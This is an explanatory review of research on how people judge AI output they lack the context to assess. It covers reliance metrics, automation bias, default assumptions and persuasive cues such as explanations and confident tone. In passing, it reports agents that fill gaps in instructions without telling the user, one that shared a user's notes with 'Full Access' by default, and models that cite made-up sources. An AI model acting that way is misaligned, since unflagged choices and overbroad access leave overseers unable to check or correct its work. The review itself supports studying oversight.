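# How people judge AI suggestions when they lack context, and what this does to human oversight

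## What is human oversight of AI, and why is it harder when a task has no single right answer?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can notice problems and correct, reject or stop what the system does. For example, a radiologist might compare a suggested diagnosis with the scan, or a programmer might review code that an AI wrote. Oversight is easiest to picture and study when each case has a right answer that someone can look up afterwards. But many of the tasks people now give to AI, such as making sense of a pile of documents or designing software, are open-ended, with several defensible results and no answer key. The people who review this work often lack the context to judge it, so their approval may be weak evidence that the work is good.

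### One request, four hidden choices

Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture company needs a new supplier of steel hinges. She asks an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out many steps itself) to compare the main suppliers and recommend one. Ten minutes later she has four pages with a ranked table, a dozen links and a recommendation. The agent had to make four decisions that her request left open, and it made them without telling her.

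| Choice | What the agent did | What the manager sees | What she would need to know to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Compared price, delivery time and product range; ignored defect rates | Three column headings | Which supplier problems have cost her company money before |
| Sources | Read the suppliers' own websites and two trade directories | Links to the pages it used | Who publishes independent tests, and which makers the directories leave out |
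| Cut-off date | Used price lists up to March | Nothing, unless she opens the links and hunts for dates | Whether steel prices have moved since March |
| Ranking method | Gave each criterion equal weight and added up the scores | An order from one to six | Whether another reasonable weighting would change the winner |

She sees mostly what the agent included, so she can't tell from the report whether it missed a supplier or failed to consider a criterion. Every sentence in the report could be accurate and the recommendation could still be wrong for her company.

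The example is invented, but the behaviour is plausible. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three junior researchers asked a research agent and then reworded after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information missing from the first, most often the question's scope, such as a period or a place. The team then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents. When the scope was removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap in 57% to 97% of runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. They asked the user about it in fewer than 2% of runs.

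One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the wording no longer mentioned the surgery, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Yet across the benchmarks, the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user who checked the links would have found little wrong.

This applies only partly to the hinges. Stronger agents than these three now exist. Also, removing a user's stated preferences, which would include the manager's criteria, did less damage than removing scope or technical terms. So there is better evidence that the unstated cut-off date causes trouble than that the unstated criteria do.

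### Oversight, reliance and bias

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They base the conditions on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. The manager can reject the report, nobody is coercing her, and she wants good hinges, but she doesn't know enough about the situation. Sterz and colleagues call the knowledge condition "epistemic access". It doesn't require perfect knowledge, only enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.

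Effective oversight would reveal and correct a problem if there were one. People can easily mistake activity that only looks like checking for effective oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how vigilant people feel, what checking they visibly do, and whether that checking could expose a fault. The manager might click all twelve links and feel thorough, but she still wouldn't learn about the maker that neither directory lists.

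The worry is older than today's AI and comes from process control and aviation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how engineers installed automatic control because it did the job better than the human operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. Nobody can follow a computer's calculations in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or reject those decisions. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She also noted that making operators keep a log, a classic way to hold their attention, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

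In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field names for two opposite failures: misuse, meaning relying on automation too much, and disuse, meaning neglecting it. These are now usually called overreliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting AI output that is right. Reliance means acting on an AI's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. The manager may distrust the report and use it anyway because her meeting starts in ten minutes.

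Two mechanisms behind overreliance are automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a person to adopt a wrong suggestion (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error). The manager makes a commission error if she copies an outdated price into her budget, and an omission error if she fails to find out that the top-ranked firm is close to bankruptcy because the report doesn't mention it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. If the manager had first seen a quote of two euros per hinge, a later quote of three would look expensive whatever the market price was.

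Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction in view. Experts replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect AI prediction at a rate of about 7%. The AI still improved their performance overall, so reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

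### Scoring reliance with an answer key

Researchers usually start with a two-by-two table when they score reliance. Suppose a clerk in the manager's office uses an AI to decide whether 100 supplier invoices match the orders. Each invoice either matches or doesn't, and an auditor later determines which. The counts are invented.

| | AI right (80 invoices) | AI wrong (20 invoices) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk accepts** | 68: appropriate reliance | 14: overreliance |
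| **Clerk rejects** | 12: underreliance | 6: appropriate rejection |

The clerk accepted 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejected 12 of the 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 15%. The clerk was correct on 74 invoices, but would have been correct on 80 by accepting every answer unread. In this office, checking made the results slightly worse because the 12 needless rejections outnumbered the 6 wrong answers the clerk caught.

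An overall score can hide how well people tell good AI advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants in one condition followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. In another condition, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The second group therefore followed correct advice about ten percentage points more often and wrong advice about eight points more often, so they agreed more but were hardly any better at telling the two apart. They would still make more correct decisions overall, because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

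A second weakness is that agreement may not show reliance, because the clerk may have reached the same verdict independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them dealt with this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the two disagreed, and check whether people switched when the AI was right and kept their own answer when it was wrong.

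For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the manager expects delivery in 20 days, the AI predicts 10 and she settles on 15, the weight is (15 − 20) / (10 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also measures only how far she moved, and we would need the true number to judge whether moving was wise.

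### Scoring reliance without one

The hinge report is hard to place in the two-by-two table. A ranking that puts price first suits a company short of cash, and one that puts defect rates first suits a company that sells expensive kitchens. Both are defensible, so the columns "AI right" and "AI wrong" don't apply to the ranking, which is the most important part of the report. Choosing a row is also hard, because the manager may keep the shortlist, drop the recommendation and paste two paragraphs into an email. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a user who agrees with a model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation, and ask whether that user relied on the model. The same difficulty arises in personal and moral advice, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, and in student essays.

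Researchers have several substitutes, and none of them replaces the answer key completely.

The simplest way to measure an AI's influence on a person is to count how many of its suggestions or words they kept, but this doesn't show why they kept them. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) also had writers justify their decisions. When the AI suggested an interpretation for a research proposal, 15 of the justifications for accepting it were vague endorsements, while 22 of those for rejecting it identified a logical flaw.

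Text similarity is a measure closely related to adoption. A researcher compares the AI's draft with the person's final version, using either edit distance (how many small changes turn one text into the other) or a score for closeness of meaning. Unlike the two-by-two table, this measure can capture partial acceptance. But a high score is ambiguous, because the person may have kept the text after careful thought or without reading it.

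Planting errors gives part of the task a right answer. The researcher hides a known fault in the AI's output and records whether people find it. Dissanayake and colleagues did this with 36 people and a coding agent, which sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that the available checks didn't catch, and sometimes code that visibly failed. This method comes closest to testing effective oversight as defined above, because it directly measures whether checking reveals a problem. However, it only covers faults that everyone would agree are faults. A manager who spots a planted wrong price has shown that she reads the figures, but she may still have no view on whether equal weights made sense.

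When a choice has no single right answer, researchers can assign the AI's preference at random, so that it favours one supplier for half the managers and a rival for the other half. If managers choose a supplier more often when the AI favours it, the AI influenced their decisions, and researchers can establish this without deciding which supplier was better. This method measures influence across a group but can't identify which managers gave in too easily.

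Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that a person who relied on the AI and failed to reach their goal relied too much. This measures something people care about, but a sensible choice can turn out badly, and the results of a bad one may take years to appear. Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, propose scoring the conversation itself for follow-up questions, context that the user adds and challenges to the AI's suggestions. They have illustrated the idea with a single constructed dialogue and say that it still needs empirical validation. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, gave 382 undergraduates a questionnaire because academic writing offers "no correctness signal" to score against. Questionnaires are cheap and can separate different styles of use, but they are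 an unreliable guide to whether oversight is effective. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

Planted errors and random assignment look like the strongest of these methods, because each has a comparison built in. Each also covers a part of the hinge report that the other doesn't.

### What a default assumption is

If the manager can't judge the weighting or the sources in her four-page report, she will go by surface cues such as fluent prose and by what she already believes about the agent. A default assumption is a belief about an AI or its output that a person holds before examining the case and acts on unless something corrects it. For example, she might assume that an agent that searches the whole web will have found all the main suppliers. The report contains no evidence for or against that belief.

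In software, "default" also means a value preset in the program that applies until a user changes it, such as sorting by price in a supplier portal. The user can usually find this setting in a menu. An AI agent makes its own choices, like the March cut-off, when an instruction leaves something unsaid. These choices may differ from one run to the next and often don't appear in any menu. How often an agent stops to ask depends partly on the software around it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. The same model asked the user in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own program and in 10.5% of runs in another.

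*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent that had to share a user's notes with someone the user barely knew. The instruction didn't specify a level of access, so the agent used the software's default, "Full Access". A user who assumed the agent would be cautious with strangers would have had no reason to check the setting. Similarly, some writing tools put a suggestion on the page before the writer asks for one. A participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026) described such suggestions as "more like a default", meaning that the text stays unless the writer objects.

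A default assumption can also be unfavourable. A colleague who believes that AI makes up its sources might discard the same report unread. If the recommendation was good, that would be underreliance.

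## What do people assume about an AI before they examine its work?

Default assumptions can make people too ready to accept or reject an AI's work. Psychologists had studied both tendencies for years before ChatGPT came out in 2022, mostly using forecasts and estimates that had a clear right answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Statistical models often predict outcomes such as students' success better than human experts do, yet people frequently prefer the human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Before the paid predictions, some participants saw a model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose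 whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. What they called algorithm aversion was therefore largely a reaction to seeing errors. The same team reported a year later, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

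In contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about an image and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, as most of Dietvorst's participants did. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

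The kind of task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes Lu and colleagues' analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need a personal approach, as in forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. If either condition was not met, they tended to prefer a human. For example, they were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, although it does both at least as well as people.

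On average, people's aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments and found a negative response of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The response was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. *In Praise of Computation* gave people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and they split about evenly. Some switched to the algorithm after learning more about it, but many didn't. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers all start with the same attitude to AI.

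### Do attitudes affect how well people review?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the worker had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They randomly varied three things and scored only the last seven tables.

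| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Early quality of the AI | First three figures all right, or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Burden of correcting | Flag an error, or flag it and type in the right figure | With the extra step, workers flagged less. They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones |
| Payment | No bonus, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful difference |

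Workers may have flagged less to save effort, since every objection now required some typing. But they were no less accurate overall, scoring 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, because they also made fewer needless corrections.

Attitude to AI predicted workers' performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, including age and sex. Some of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers had these answers for only 1,230 people. They also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

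Another reason not to conclude that sceptics make better reviewers in general is that four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. As an invented example, suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong figures and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. With this study's mix of figures, the sceptic scores about 76% and the enthusiast 73%. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, the sceptic would score 71% and the enthusiast 87%. Scepticism improves accuracy when the AI is often wrong, but many deployed systems are wrong much less often than this one.

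Early quality had no effect, which is surprising because other researchers had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may have arrived with beliefs too firm for three examples to change, or may have judged each figure separately. Some workers may also not have noticed that the first three figures were wrong, in which case they had no reason to think worse of the AI.

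### How far experience moves a belief

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) removed that last uncertainty by showing people the right answer every time. Their 240 participants used what looked like a single AI assistant for ten items each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. After seeing the result, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

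People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate. By the study's estimates, the odds of delegating were about 1.4 times as high when people believed the AI was 20 points more accurate. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, though this association was weaker. Before they had seen the AI do anything, people with more general trust in automation already thought it was more accurate, with starting estimates about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

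The team then compared the changes in belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. The right amount depends on how much evidence the belief already rests on, which the team inferred from participants' predictions of what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong answer.

Suppose the purchasing manager thinks an AI has an 80% chance of reading a supplier's price list correctly, and she holds this belief about as firmly as if she had seen three earlier cases. The AI then misreads a list. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the rule gives:

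change = (outcome − belief) / (earlier cases + new cases) = (0 − 0.80) / (3 + 1) = −0.20

Under the rule, her confidence should fall by 20 points, to 60%. But Biswas and colleagues found a slope of about 0.52 between the changes people made and the changes the rule required. At that rate, her confidence falls by only about 10 points, to 70%. If the AI misreads the next list too, her confidence should be down to 48% under the rule, but at the observed rate it is still about 63%. The slope is an average over many people, and it barely changed when the team treated inconsistent answers differently.

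This seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people are less willing to use a model after seeing it make errors. But that work counted how many people chose the model, and a small loss of confidence is enough to change the choice of someone who rates their own judgment almost as highly as the model's. The slope also combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so it could hide a stronger reaction to errors.

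Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational, because the AI's accuracy on pictures was no guide to its accuracy on grammar. That seems too strict outside the laboratory, where a model that does one job badly may well do others badly too. But the habit did mislead people in this experiment, where someone who went from pictures to grammar was likely to overestimate the AI's accuracy.

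### The same mark under two labels

Sometimes a person's only evidence about a source is its name. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. The teachers then gave their own mark, which they could work out by counting, because a list showed which of the five answers were correct.

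When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.94 points for the human label and 1.82 for the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

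So the teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was too strict. The effect was modest, since both groups removed roughly half of the three-point error in the harsh version. It seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlapped with those for other teachers.

Goulas and colleagues think that strictness makes an AI look competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, and were generally somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students at all, yet they still relied on it.

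Other experts give AI predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did this, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated each prediction as independent of their own reading, but when a doctor and an AI look at the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

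### Why uneven ability misleads people

People apply their expectations of other people to machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews decades of research in which users applied norms such as politeness to computers, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. People judge a machine's ability in a similar way. If a colleague can translate a legal contract, we assume she can also count its clauses, because people who can do the hard task can nearly always do the easy one.

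This inference is less safe with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems that excel at complex tasks may still invent citations, and that irrelevant details in a maths problem can make their answers much less accurate. Researchers call such ability "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A high average score doesn't help users much if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

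*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing an AI get one question right or wrong and then judging how it would do on another. The judgments followed consistent patterns, but the AI's performance often didn't match them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises this work as finding that people predicted well from one task to the next when a human had answered, but poorly when a language model had. The 2025 paper also describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for the AI.

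A better model can therefore produce worse results. Suppose a weak model can answer half of all questions correctly and its failures are easy to foresee. People give it only the simple questions, and it gets 95% of those right. A stronger model can answer 85% of all questions correctly. After it answers a few difficult ones well, people give it every question, and it gets 85% right. These numbers are invented, but Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

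However, people don't always penalize an AI more for odd failures, such as errors on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But they differed little between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and errors on hard ones ($0.25), and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

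Anthis and colleagues suggest that part of what matters is whether people can see a tool's limits. Everyone understands that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. In their experiment, the errors depended on diagram size, and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. The limits of a general-purpose assistant are much harder to see.

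### What carries over to open-ended tasks

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers, and some of the results depend on that. The 0.52 slope, for example, comes from people who were shown the correct answer after every item. The purchasing manager may never learn whether another ranking of suppliers would have served her better, so she has little evidence to correct her belief about the agent. Starting beliefs should therefore last longer in open-ended work, though these experiments didn't test that.

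Some indirect evidence also supports this. In *Bias in the Loop*, workers caught 82% of errors that involved a miscopied figure but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Even the harder errors had a right answer, so the result shows the effect of lacking knowledge, which is only part of the difficulty with open-ended tasks. The stronger deference among humanities teachers would also fit, but they did the same task as the other participants, which was to count correct answers from a list.

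Early impressions might matter more in open-ended work than they did for Beck's participants. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026), on using AI to make sense of documents, argues that satisfying early results give people a good image of the AI and lead them to rely on it too much. The paper draws this argument from design research and notes that few studies have examined overreliance in sensemaking. The argument is plausible because a person can be satisfied with a summary without knowing whether it is good.

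People may be less likely to reject an AI's draft outright, because they can rewrite the parts they dislike. In Dietvorst's later experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could change them even slightly. Those forecasts were numerical, though, so the finding may not apply to written drafts. Changing a few words in a report also doesn't show that someone has checked the rest.

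Some people avoid the problem by choosing carefully what they hand over to AI. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 13 software developers said they use AI for work with a standard solution and avoid it for work that depends on a project's history or business rules. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. This policy is sensible if people follow it as consistently as they say, but it requires them to know which parts of a task they can judge. The manager could have checked the prices in her report but might not have realised that the ranking also depended on how the agent weighted them.

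## What do people go by when they cannot judge the substance?

A person who can't tell whether an AI's work is good can either check it, which takes time, or go by cues. A cue is a surface feature, such as fluent prose, a citation or a passing test, that people treat as a sign of quality. Relying on cues is sometimes reasonable, because a proper check can take more time than it is likely to save.

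### When checking pays

As a simple rule, checking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output has a defect, and q is the chance that a check would find that defect. L is the loss if the defect gets through, and c is the effort a check takes. L and c must be in the same unit, and minutes work well for office tasks.

Suppose the purchasing manager gets a report from her agent every week. She thinks 2% of the reports contain a serious mistake and that a five-minute check would catch half of those. A missed mistake takes 200 minutes to put right. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.5 × 200, or 2 minutes, so she should skip it. Over 100 reports she would spend 500 minutes checking and save 200. The answer changes with the inputs:

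| Situation | p | q | L | Benefit | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are rare | 0.02 | 0.5 | 200 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Mistakes are more common | 0.10 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Mistakes are more common, but she lacks context | 0.10 | 0.1 | 200 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Mistakes are more common, but others bear most of the loss | 0.10 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 5 | No |

When the manager lacks context, checking is no longer worth her time, only because she would miss nine defects out of ten. The agent is no more reliable, and its mistakes are no less harmful. It is reasonable for her to skip the check, but her company is still exposed to all the defects. Telling her to be more careful would mostly waste her time unless someone also gave her the missing context.

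In the last row, the workshop spends 160 of the 200 minutes it takes to fix each mistake. A check is still worth 10 minutes to the company but only 2 to the manager, who has to do it.

People's accounts of their own work fit the rule fairly well. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result, rather than by deadline or complexity. Responsibility also matters. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), developers who felt highly accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, and one said that approving code "puts my name on it". *AI Where It Matters* (2025) found that developers who felt more accountable insisted on deliberate review. These are self-reports, though, and people may check less than they say.

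For open-ended tasks, q can be low because it doesn't occur to people that the AI had a choice. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied people using an agent to analyse data, where different reasonable methods can give different results. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested another method. Likewise, it doesn't occur to the purchasing manager that the equal weights behind her ranking were a choice.

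The rule leaves out the harm a reviewer does by "correcting" good work. It also treats each case separately, although an occasional check teaches the reviewer how reliable the AI is, and regular practice keeps their skills up. A developer interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported getting rusty from generating everything with AI. Most importantly, p is a belief. If the manager thinks 2% of reports are defective and the true figure is 10%, she will follow the rule correctly and still make the wrong choice.

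### How much a cue can tell

A cue is useful only to the extent that it is more common in good work than in bad. Suppose 10% of an AI's outputs are defective, and that 95% of the sound outputs and 90% of the defective ones read well. Out of 1,000 outputs, 855 are sound and read well, and 90 are defective and read well. The chance that a well-written output is defective is therefore

90 / (90 + 855) = 9.5%

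The chance of a defect was 10% before reading, so the reader learns almost nothing from good prose. Bad prose is more informative, because 10 of the 55 outputs that read badly are defective, or about 18%. But readers rarely get that warning from an AI that usually writes well.

The danger comes from overrating the cue. A reader might assume that only 30% of defective outputs read well, perhaps because careless people often write carelessly. That reader would put the chance of a defect in a well-written output at about 3.4%. With the manager's numbers for the other quantities (q = 0.5, L = 200, c = 5), a check would seem to be worth 3.4 minutes, less than the 5 it takes, so the reader would skip it. The check is actually worth 9.5 minutes, so the reader should do it.

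### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT, to find out which cues they used. Each person had three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer.

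The participants said they went by how well ChatGPT explained its answer, whether it gave sources and whether it contradicted itself. In a second round, the researchers asked them to press ChatGPT with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a claim that it was wrong. The participants submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence that the answer is right, since a model can easily repeat a mistake.

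Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in which they gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each. Every question came with one response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The response contained either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, and never told participants whether an answer was right.

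| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, adding an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8. People couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, and on a seven-point scale they rated Theta's justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

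Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked also spent about one minute longer on the task. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who does.

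Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when it gave no explanation). Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If an AI attached poor sources, people who didn't open them might become just as confident, and people who opened them would learn much less.

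Contradictions were the best warning sign. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 69.7% of people agreed with it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. So some people noticed, but most still accepted the answer, even though the text was short and checking it took no expertise. The comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

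A consistent explanation is much less informative than a contradictory one. In Kim's small set, a quarter of the defective outputs and none of the sound ones contained a contradiction. At those rates, finding no contradiction lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to only 7.7%.

### Length and a confident tone

Longer answers also persuade people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was right, using only what the AI had written. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

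The researchers measured how well people's confidence ratings separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who saw the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' normal wording therefore didn't convey much of the information in those probabilities.

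Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and tone of the explanations. People were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

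Tone also had a strong effect, and it can be a useful cue. People were less confident when the AI wrote that it was not sure. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the AI's. They chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

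A confident tone can lead people to rely on wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers that sounded certain about 65% of the time. The paper multiplies this rate by how often a model is wrong while sounding certain, to estimate the chance that a person will rely on such an answer. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Similar wording is therefore a much less reliable sign of a correct answer when it comes from the weaker model.

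Help from an AI can also leave people confident in their mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with or without assistance. Those given retrieved evidence or AI explanations had an average confidence above 0.6 out of 1 even when they were wrong. People without assistance were mostly guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low. The time people spent on a claim was hardly related to whether they judged it correctly.

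Not every change in presentation matters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets, one from a census and one about students, and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The dataset mattered more, with confidence matching accuracy better on the census cases.

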